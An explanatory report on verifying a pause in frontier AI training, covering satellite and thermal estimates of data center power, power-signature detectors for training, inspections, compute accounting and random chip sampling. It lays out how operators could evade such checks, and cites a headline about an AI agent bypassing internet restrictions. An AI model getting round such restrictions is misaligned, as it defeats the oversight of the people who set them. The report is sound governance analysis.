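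Epoch AI reports two cases in which it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the full model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. Against other reference values, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data after first finding larger errors. More cautiously, 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means about 71 to 140 MW, with one site in five outside that range. Going by product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, because the same equipment can run at different operating points and an image doesn't show how fast the fans turn.

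Misidentifying the equipment causes a larger error. Epoch AI first estimated the Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. The two look similar from above, but the condensers remove less heat for their size. The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that produced a plausible number would have been harder to catch, so it helps to compare several kinds of evidence.

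Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, based on direct reports of power capacity and on its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Although the evidence was unusually rich, the highest estimate was 1.37 times the lowest, a spread about as large as the typical error of the cooling method.

Substations can also help a verifier estimate capacity, as the first Colossus site in Memphis shows. In July 2024, the local utility published a satellite image marking an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW. The utility gave the same figure in May 2025. At that time, Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300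 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now estimates 340 MW of IT power. The grid was due to supply only 300 MW, so a verifier who counted only substations would have underestimated the site, which also has its own gas turbines.

Those turbines provide a small real example of verification by overhead imagery. The owner, xAI, had permits for 15 temporary turbines. In April 2025, aerial photographs commissioned by critics of the site showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines that regulators had by then approved. The observers succeeded because they knew where the site was, had a permitted number to compare with their count, and could see the turbines outdoors. Observers checking a limit on training runs would meet only the first of these conditions.

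### The claimed gigawatt at Colossus 2

In early 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had reached a gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. Musk's figure is nearly three times that, a gap far larger than the method's usual error. The site could perhaps have drawn more than 350 MW briefly, but not continuously without overheating.

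The company then caught up. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes three estimates for June 2026: about 830 MW from a figure in a company filing to investors, about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 MW for August. Musk's claim therefore seems to have been several months early. The speed of growth matters more for verification. The site gained roughly 600 MW in about half a year, so a January inventory would have been badly out of date by summer. Verifying a pause would therefore require frequent new images, even of known sites.

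### From power to chips

Sometimes Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has. It can then calculate the power directly:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead is the ratio of IT power to server power, 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the one based on cooling and uses it as a check where it can. In most cases it has to go the other way:

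- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- Performance = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip
- H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead is a server's power divided by the total power of its AI chips, and performance is again the peak 8-bit speed. For example, an H100 draws 0.7 kW and a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kW, so the server overhead is about 1.82. Multiplying 0.7 kW by 1.82 and 1.14 gives 1.45 kW of IT power per chip, so a site with 100 MW of IT power that contains only H100s would hold about 69,000 of them.

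The calculation depends on the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. Epoch AI infers it from the data center's owner and the date it opened. It keeps records of which companies have bought which chips and assumes that a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200, and that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips. This method works for companies whose purchases are fairly well known, but it would work less well for a government that bought through intermediaries.

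The choice of chip makes a large difference. At the ratio of power to computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, a 100 MW site would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio for Amazon's New Carlisle site, it would have 79,000. Omaha shows the same effect within one campus. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to every building there, including two that Google has not yet begun to build:

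| Building at Omaha | Opening (actual or expected) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 401,000 |

The last building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same power, though the figures for 2028 depend on chip forecasts. If Google replaced the first building's chips with the last building's, an estimate based only on cooling equipment would not change.

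According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing hardware behind AI, argued in late 2024 that images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because one could hardly tell from them how many chips a site had, what type they were or how much power it consumed. Their doubt about chips has held up, since Epoch AI's capacity estimates depend on sales records and company statements for that information. Their doubt about power now looks too strong for a site's maximum, because an error factor of 1.4 is small enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. They were right about actual consumption, which varies from hour to hour and which optical images cannot measure. Thermal images and electricity records are better suited to measuring it.

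When a verifier does not know which chips a site uses, it is enough for many purposes to assume the most efficient chips the owner could have obtained. This gives an upper limit on the site's computing capacity. If that limit is below the threshold, the site needs no further attention. Otherwise, the verifier can ask for an explanation or a visit. The drawback is more false alarms at old sites with slow chips.

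### A test in China

Most of this experience comes from the United States, where permits are public and companies often talk about their sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a harder case. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's comparison with Colossus 2 implies.

Workers began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The finished buildings in the western and southern zones have enough cooling for AI chips, but the northern zone does not, so Epoch AI leaves it out. The analysts dated each building's opening from small details in satellite images. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces in the picture. These traces appeared on some of the first building's cooling towers in June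 2025. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above the first building's towers but not above those of another building, where a crane still stood. By May, that building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front of it, and Epoch AI counted it as operational.

Epoch AI also used Chinese documents. After a local government announced in September 2026 that another building had passed a completion filing, Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers. A verifier in China could therefore use documents as well as pictures, though the documents are fewer and less detailed than American permits.

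The chip count is the weakest part of the estimate. For each building, Epoch AI multiplies the reported chip capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of occupied racks across the Horinger New Area, a district that also contains other data centers. If Huawei filled every rack at its own campus, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. The higher figure would move the site into the group that states must declare first under the phased plan by Scher and colleagues.

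Horinger shows that outsiders can track a known Chinese site building by building with much the same methods as in Nebraska. It is weak evidence that they could have found the site unaided, because officials publicly celebrated its groundbreaking. The accuracy of the estimates is also unchecked, because Epoch AI has no measured value for the site's power or chips. Horinger is also only one of many campuses. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the business intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese research institute with government ties that counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. Some of those projects may never have opened, so a verifier would have to check the listed sites in satellite images before relying on the count.

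### How small a site the method can find

The most direct evidence on the detection limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. From this result, they estimate that data centers can be reliably detected above about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

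The paper does not report the total number of sites in the sample, and the strength of the result depends on it. If the classifier found 10 out of 10 large sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 out of 30, the upper limit would be about 10 percent, and with 100 out of 100, about 3 percent. Four small sites are also too few to show where detection starts to fail, and none of them were between 3.2 and 10 MW.

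Koopmanschap and Barten's paper also does not report a false alarm rate, which would largely determine whether such a program could search a whole country. For every million buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads, which analysts could work through, while one that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would produce 10,000.

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a change somewhere around 10 MW. Large, ground-mounted cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and vendors' designs for 1 MW use ordinary air-cooled chillers instead. Cooling towers are also rare on small buildings. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of them beside a 2,000 square meter building would stand out. The classifier's result fits this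 explanation, but an owner who wanted to conceal a site could choose different cooling.

Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. This figure measures how much one small project has catalogued so far, not how much outsiders can find. The project concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its coverage rose quickly, from about 15 percent in November 2025, when the database had 13 American sites, to 44 percent across 86 sites by September 2026, because Epoch AI widened its search.

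The 46 percent is thus closer to a minimum for what open sources can find, and intelligence agencies have better sensors and more staff. But even they might not find the rest. Epoch AI warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could together have significant computing capacity. A blind test would be more informative. Analysts would search a region where the testers already had a complete list of sites, without seeing that list.

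Chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents now would hold about 41,000 in three years. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the fifth building at Omaha, the same site would hold about 51,000. If a violator could get chips this efficient, a site near the smallest size that Clymer's classifier detects could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two months, compared with nine months for 10,000 H100s.

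## Telling from outside whether a site is running and whether it is training

A capacity estimate gives the most power a site could use. To check a pause, the verifier also needs to know whether the site is drawing power and whether its chips are training a model. Pictures and electricity records can often show that a site is running. Training is harder to recognize because its characteristic sign is power use that rises and falls about once a second, too fast for a satellite to follow.

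### Moving fans, parked cars and heat

Ordinary satellite pictures provide the cheapest evidence. In an image of Meta's campus at Eagle Mountain, Utah, many cooling fans show the same colored traces as at Horinger, and cars are parked at the entrances of two buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats this as strong evidence that both buildings are operating. The fans are better evidence than the cars, because staff also come to a building while they are still fitting it out. Motionless fans are weaker evidence, because a working site may need only some of its fans on a cold day.

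Infrared cameras measure the warmth of surfaces and also work at night. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider them particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from so many chips is hard to hide. They note that an owner could try to hide it by building underground or sending the heat into a large body of water.

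SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images with pixels of 3.5 meters, small enough to show individual parts of a cooling plant or electrical yard. In January 2026 it released an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which it said showed which sections were active and which were dormant (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). SatVu also claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its satellites can detect when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before any public announcement.

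These are a vendor's claims, and the dates fit poorly with its promise of near-real-time monitoring. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to the European Space Agency. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* database lists HotSat-2's launch date as March 30, 2026. SatVu therefore had no working satellite when it released the Texas image, which must have been about two years old if HotSat-1 took it.

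HotSat-2 has since provided better evidence, though not from a data center. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the satellite imaged activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil. This is a single example chosen by the company that sells the imagery.

SatVu advertises up to 20 visits a day, but according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*, this would take ten satellites. The company planned to launch its third in 2026. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, so one pass over all of China would need about 600,000 images. For now, thermal imaging can be used to check known sites but not to search a whole country.

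A more basic limit is that an observer cannot tell from heat alone whether machines are doing AI work. The machines in the Rockdale picture mine bitcoin and do no AI work, yet they heat their coolers just as AI chips would.

### Electricity from the grid and from turbines

Electricity records cover the time between pictures. A verifier could install a meter on a supply line or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, obtain grid data through espionage. The records also help find unknown sites. A constant load of 100 MW uses about 0.9 TWh a year, which would be too little to notice in a large country's statistics but would make the owner one of a local utility's biggest customers. The verifier could list these customers and ask what each one does.

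Many large, steady electricity loads would have an innocent explanation, because Bitcoin mines, aluminum smelters and some chemical plants also draw power day and night. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared China's energy consumption with its reported economic growth to check for exaggeration, but they cite no case in which anyone found a hidden data center through electricity records.

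A site that generates its own power may hardly appear in grid records, but its gas turbines release a lot of heat outdoors. At Memphis, observers counted xAI's turbines in ordinary photographs, and a thermal image could show which were running. Exhaust gases are less useful. *Detection of Illegal Kiln Activity During SMOG Period* (2023) describes a method for finding working brick kilns that combines heat readings from one satellite with gas readings from another, but each of the gas readings it uses covers 7 by 7 km. Over a city, such a reading would mix a data center's exhaust with exhaust from traffic and nearby factories.

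Metered energy also puts a limit on how much computing a site could have done:

- Total FLOP = energy used × FLOP per unit of energy

Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 140 GWh. That figure depends heavily on the chips. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW cluster at Meta with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, which they say do twice as much work per watt as H100s. The same run would use roughly 70 GWh on GB200s.

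The owner of one of the largest sites could fit in such a run without an unusual electricity bill. Colossus 2 would need less than a tenth of its monthly capacity for it, and data centers normally leave more than that unused. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the method in detail, and a later paper that draws on this line of work concludes that total energy use places only a weak limit on how much computation a deceptive operator could hide.

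### How training moves a site's power

Because the chips in a large training run work in step, their power use rises and falls together. It is near its maximum while the chips calculate and can drop almost to the idle level while they combine their results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of these swings from a large production run on H100 racks. The researchers, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, wanted to protect the power grid, which such swings can damage. Most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second), and they report that a single data center's power can swing by tens of megawatts.

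*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives frequencies of the same order of magnitude but somewhat lower, at 0.05 to 1 hertz. In the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), computation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. If power falls by 30 percent for the rest of the cycle, the power draw of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, whose processors use about 70 MW, would swing by about 21 MW.

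Larger jumps in power use occur when a job starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts these at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. It contrasts AI clusters with traditional industrial loads, which lack such fast, internally synchronized changes. Frequent power readings could therefore help tell a training site from a smelter, though monthly totals could not.

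Inference uses power in a different pattern. The model processes the user's prompt in a short burst of high power, then produces its answer piece by piece at lower power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier measurements that separate these two phases. Since users send requests at different times, the bursts largely average out across a site. The site's total power then follows demand, rising when people are awake and falling when they sleep, though it varies less for a service with users on every continent.

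Ordinary power records are too slow to show the training cycle. Utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Even Meta's system reads critical equipment no more than once every three seconds. A verifier can use such records to see whether a site follows a daily rhythm or runs at full load, but would need a faster meter to see the training cycle.

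### What detectors have achieved

Three recent studies tested software that recognizes training from power or related readings. One of them, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used nine counters that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power, read once a second. This adds almost no overhead, but the operator's software reads the counters and could falsify the readings.

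Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples, at ten million readings a second, while the chip trained a language model, ran one, or did non-AI work. The samples covered 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From these readings, software could tell the three kinds of work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, which takes less power than the rest of the training cycle.

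A verifier outside the site cannot attach a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore examines what a single meter on the whole site's power supply could detect. The training cycle would appear on such a meter as extra power at one frequency, usually near 1 hertz. Slow chips, heat and network congestion make that frequency drift, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

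Their method follows the drift. The software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures the power at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then looks for the path through the pieces that has the highest score:

- Score = (sum of ln(power at the chosen frequency ÷ median power in the band) − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of pieces

A frequency step is 0.0625 hertz. A steady training cycle scores high because its power stays well above the median and the path can bend slightly to follow it. Random fluctuations from inference score low because a path would have to keep jumping to stay on the peaks. The software reports training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1 percent of samples without a large training run reach.

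In simulations, this method found all the training runs when the frequency drifted moderately and 96 percent when it drifted strongly. The better of two fixed-frequency tests found 98 percent of them without drift and 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, but at one reading a second detection fell to 33 percent.

| Study | Source of the readings | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
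|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside: counters on the chip | 98.2% average accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Inside: probe on one chip's power cable | 97% accuracy without disguise | 48–88% of training samples found, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter on the site's supply | At least 96% of training runs found, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs found within a day |

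The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which method is best, but they do show that accuracy depends on whether the operator is trying to hide. Disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, though they measured this on a very small model.

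At a false alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining the evidence from many periods. Their combined test raised an alarm on only three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The study's main weakness is that all its data came from a model. Published measurements support the part of the model that covers training, but the researchers had to construct the part that covers inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. On a real site, they would set the threshold with readings from a period known to be free of training, or with artificial data derived from the readings themselves. Scher and Thiergart add that temporary access to the code would help by giving the verifier correctly labeled examples. An outsider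 has no such access, and an operator could supply misleading examples. No one in the three studies recognized training at a real data center from outside.

### Smoothing the power

The rise and fall in power use during training may also disappear for reasons unrelated to cheating. Power plants need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand, according to Nvidia, and repeated swings can stress equipment. Utilities therefore limit how quickly a site may change its load, and operators are learning to smooth out the swings.

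Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the swings in power draw during AI training. Software can give the chips meaningless calculations whenever their power drops, which slowed the real work by less than 5 percent in the researchers' tests. A feature of Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, this raised energy use by 10.5 percent. Batteries in the racks can charge when the chips' power drops and discharge when it rises, which wastes little energy but requires more equipment.

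Meta already uses the software method, with a program that can draw almost 800 W per chip during the gaps. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the training pulses in a large cluster and reduced performance by less than 3 percent. Their evidence is a plot of the cluster's power, and a detector like that of Kimpson and colleagues might still pick up pulses too faint to see in a plot. The chip feature removes less of the variation. Even at its highest setting, power can vary by about 20 percent of the chip's rating, which is why Choukse and colleagues say it could not hold a 100 MW job within a range of 10 MW.

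Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough battery would remove the signal from the site's power supply. They would then place a meter inside the site, either between the battery and the chips or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Choukse and colleagues urge developers to make training less synchronized for the sake of the grid, but this would also weaken the signal at its source.

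A smooth load is therefore weak evidence of whether a site is training. A pause agreement could not sensibly forbid smoothing, because that would put the grid at risk. It could require operators to share readings taken before smoothing, but the verifier would then depend on access again.

### Batch inference and reinforcement learning

Some inference looks like training. Companies run large batches of work that nobody is waiting for, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, and a site that kept its chips busy with this all night would have no daily rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that batch work and servers that only process prompts may also run in regular cycles, and that their detector could mistake either for training. A chip's own power control can also produce a regular oscillation.

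Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, because it is training that looks mostly like inference. The model attempts tasks by running ordinary inference, and the attempts need not start or finish together. If a run used 100 MW and nine tenths of that went to attempts, only 10 MW would go to the synchronized updates of the model, and these might happen only some of the time.

Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues tested reinforcement learning. The signal from its update phase may be strong enough to detect, especially with a probe close to the chips, but the 96 or 97 percent figures may not carry over. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning now takes up much of the computation at the frontier.

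A verifier cannot assume that every very large site is used for training. Meta can use the 83,000 processors in its cluster for either training or inference, which contradicts the assumption in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* that inference is small in scale and runs in separate, low-power facilities.

### What outsiders could have seen of OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced two partial pauses in 2026, which make a useful test. On August 18, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. After a new incident on September 20, the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which those models use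 tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It kept serving users during both pauses.

A satellite over the Stargate site at Abilene, where Fithian believes OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, would probably have recorded spinning fans and warm chillers before, during and after each pause. The load would have dropped only if OpenAI had left chips idle. By Epoch AI's overhead estimates, 100,000 GB200 processors at full power account for about 210 MW of IT power, or a quarter of the site's 824 MW. A thermal camera or an electricity meter might have shown a drop of that size. But load can also fall that much in normal use, and a company short of computing capacity has good reason to use the freed chips to serve its customers.

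A fast meter on the site's supply might have done better if nobody was smoothing the power, but this is far from certain because OpenAI staff helped write the paper on smoothing. Even a perfect training detector would have been little help in verifying the August pause, because OpenAI had stopped only one kind of training. The detector would have shown that the site was still training, which was consistent with the announcement. In September, the verifier would have needed to know which model the chips were working on and whether it was using tools, and there is no known way to tell either from power readings.

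No one reported an outside check of either pause. The public knows about them only because OpenAI announced them, and would not have known if the company had quietly resumed a week early.

### Which pauses can be confirmed from outside

Outsiders could confirm a complete shutdown of known sites. Chillers and turbines would be cold, and a meter on the supply would read close to zero. The rule would have to require operators to cut power to the machines, because idle chips still use some electricity and make a site look lightly loaded. Occasional satellite images would not be enough. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at the same local time on every orbit, so an operator could predict when it will pass and run the machines at other times. Continuous metering would close that gap, as would satellites that pass at different times.

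A cap on each site's total power would be almost as easy to check, because the meter measures exactly what the rule limits. The cap would slow training, but it would also reduce service to users. A freeze on construction is visible for the reasons given earlier, and heat would also reveal when a finished building that should stay empty starts to run.

Nobody can currently confirm from outside that a site has stopped training while it continues inference, or that its training runs stay below a limit. Outside evidence is more useful for raising suspicion. If the power draw of a site declared as inference-only pulses strongly and regularly near 1 hertz, the verifier has good reason to request a visit, although batch work might explain the pulse. The absence of a pulse is much weaker evidence that a site isn't training, since the operator may be smoothing the load or doing reinforcement learning.

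## Inspecting sites and monitoring them from within

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips, meter the servers and check records of what the machines computed. According to Scher and Thiergart, states could start physical inspections immediately if the host agreed. If a pause switches the site off, inspectors need proof that the hardware stays off. A pause that permits inference leaves the chips running, so inspectors need proof that none of the work is training.

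| Step | What the inspector learns | What the host reveals | How a violation would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Sites, owners, number and type of chips | Locations and capacity | Satellite images or sales records contradict the list |
| Design check | Rooms, power lines, cooling, network routes | Building plans | A room, cable or pipe missing from the plans |
| Chip count | Serial numbers | Layout of the halls | Missing, extra or swapped chips |
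| Continuous monitoring, site off | Whether the servers have power | Almost nothing more | A broken seal or a meter reading above zero |
| Continuous monitoring, inference permitted | Power use, traffic, amount of work | Records of models and workloads | Chip-hours or traffic that nobody can explain |
| Sampling of workloads | Whether selected work happened as declared | Code, data and weights, inside protected computers | A result that inspectors cannot reproduce |
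| Challenge inspection | Whether a suspicion is correct | Parts of a site the host had not opened | Undeclared chips, or a refusal of access |

### From the declaration to the chip count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues) divides the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the list of sites is complete, whether the declared uses account for all the computing at those sites, whether the declared work happened, and whether it complies with the rule. A violator would exploit whichever check was weakest, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites is of little use if the list of sites is incomplete.

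The design check comes from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a facility with its plans, partly through visits during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. In a data center, inspectors would look for hidden power cables, backup generators without meters, and halls that could hold undeclared chips. Most of the sites a pause would cover already exist, so inspectors would have to trace cables and pipes in finished buildings, which is slower.

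Inspectors then count the chips. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, which an inspector can compare with the declared list. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If a pair of inspectors needed two minutes per server, ten pairs would finish in about 42 hours. After the count, security cameras can watch the doors and halls, mainly to ensure that no declared chips leave. Data centers already have cameras, but a verifier would want tamper-evident ones and would check the recordings on site.

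A correct count does not show what the chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues think data center inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips also kept some kind of activity log.

### Keeping the hardware off

Power-off is much simpler to check. The operator would disconnect the server halls, and inspectors would put numbered seals on the breakers and a meter on each line that supplies the servers. Lighting and fire protection still need electricity, and if the meters included them, their power use could hide the 20 kW that a cluster of 16 H100s draws. Inspectors would return at irregular intervals to check the seals and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, in case someone had replaced working chips with broken ones.

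The host reveals very little in this mode. Inspectors don't need to see code, data or model weights, and the owner can remove the storage drives before the inspection.

The weak point is how fast a state could restart. If it broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, other governments would know within hours, but they would have little time to act, because a site the size of Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. Inspectors could gain time by having the operator remove parts that every server needs, such as power supplies or optical network modules, and storing them in another country. To restart, technicians would then have to obtain thousands of parts and install them by hand.

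### Permitting inference but not training

If the chips are allowed to run, inspectors can start by measuring power between the chips and any battery that smooths the load. But the training detectors described earlier were not tested on reinforcement learning, and inspectors cannot tell from a pattern in the power how much work the chips did.

Compute accounting addresses the second problem. The verifier measures how many hours the chips were active and asks the operator to explain them with declared work. One version that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

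- Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of the peak that efficient software reaches)

Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the operator declares 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference. If the verifier assumes that the software reaches 20 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the declared inference accounts for all the hours. But if the software really reached 25 percent, the inference took only about 58 million chip-hours. The operator could have used the other 14 million for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training at 40 percent utilization, which is 20 times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

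The verifier should therefore assume a high share. An honest operator with slower software could not then account for all its hours, and the verifier would have to help it become more efficient or accept some unexplained hours. This problem is hard to solve because the share varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues conclude that this kind of accounting suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. It could be used to verify a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP more easily than one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

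Another approach makes large training runs impractical by limiting the network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry prompts and answers but would be too slow for the gradients that chips exchange in training. At 1 gigabit per second, for example, sending one full set of gradients for the largest Llama 3 model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 1.8 hours, and a large run repeats that exchange many thousands of times. Text for a great many users needs only a few megabits per second.

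Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising because minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Inspectors would need to check the cabling and keep monitoring it. The limit works much better for some rules than for others. Without any outside link, a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, but would need six years for 10²⁵. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication than pre-training, and inference needs a faster link to produce video than to produce text.

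Inspectors could also record network traffic. A network tap copies some of the data that passes between servers, and software compares the copies with the declared work. A tap on a server's connections might receive 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Links between individual chips carry around ten times as much and use proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign to allow tapping. If the traffic is encrypted, the tap is useless unless the operator shares the key.

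The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. With "secure boot", a chip starts only with approved basic software, which could log every job. "Confidential Computing" lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, so others can trust the answer without seeing the data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this. But individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features, and a state that owns the chips would have plenty of time to attack them. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips.

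### Checking a random sample of chips

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because a large training run leaves traces on many of them. This idea goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from 2022. If a given share of the chips has broken the rule, the chance of catching at least one is:

- Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips that broke the rule)^(number of checks)

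If 1 percent of the chips are in violation, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, so inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. For 95 percent confidence, inspectors need 29 checks if a tenth of the chips are in violation and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

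The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips, choose from it at random and always recognize a chip used to break the rule. If they recognized only half of these chips, 300 checks would succeed 78 percent of the time. If the violator's chips were missing from the list, no number of checks would find them. Shavit therefore combines inspections with a directory of who owns each chip.

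Recognition is the difficult part, since a chip normally keeps no trace of last month's work. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software stops it briefly at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that only this exact copy would produce, and keeps it where the owner cannot change it. An inspector later does three things:

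1. Compare the serial number with the one requested, which also shows that the owner still has the chip.
2. Read the stored fingerprints.
3. Look for physical signs that someone has tampered with the logging.

The owner then has to explain each fingerprint with a record of the work that produced those weights. This would be easier under a complete ban on training. Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so every fingerprint should match an approved model.

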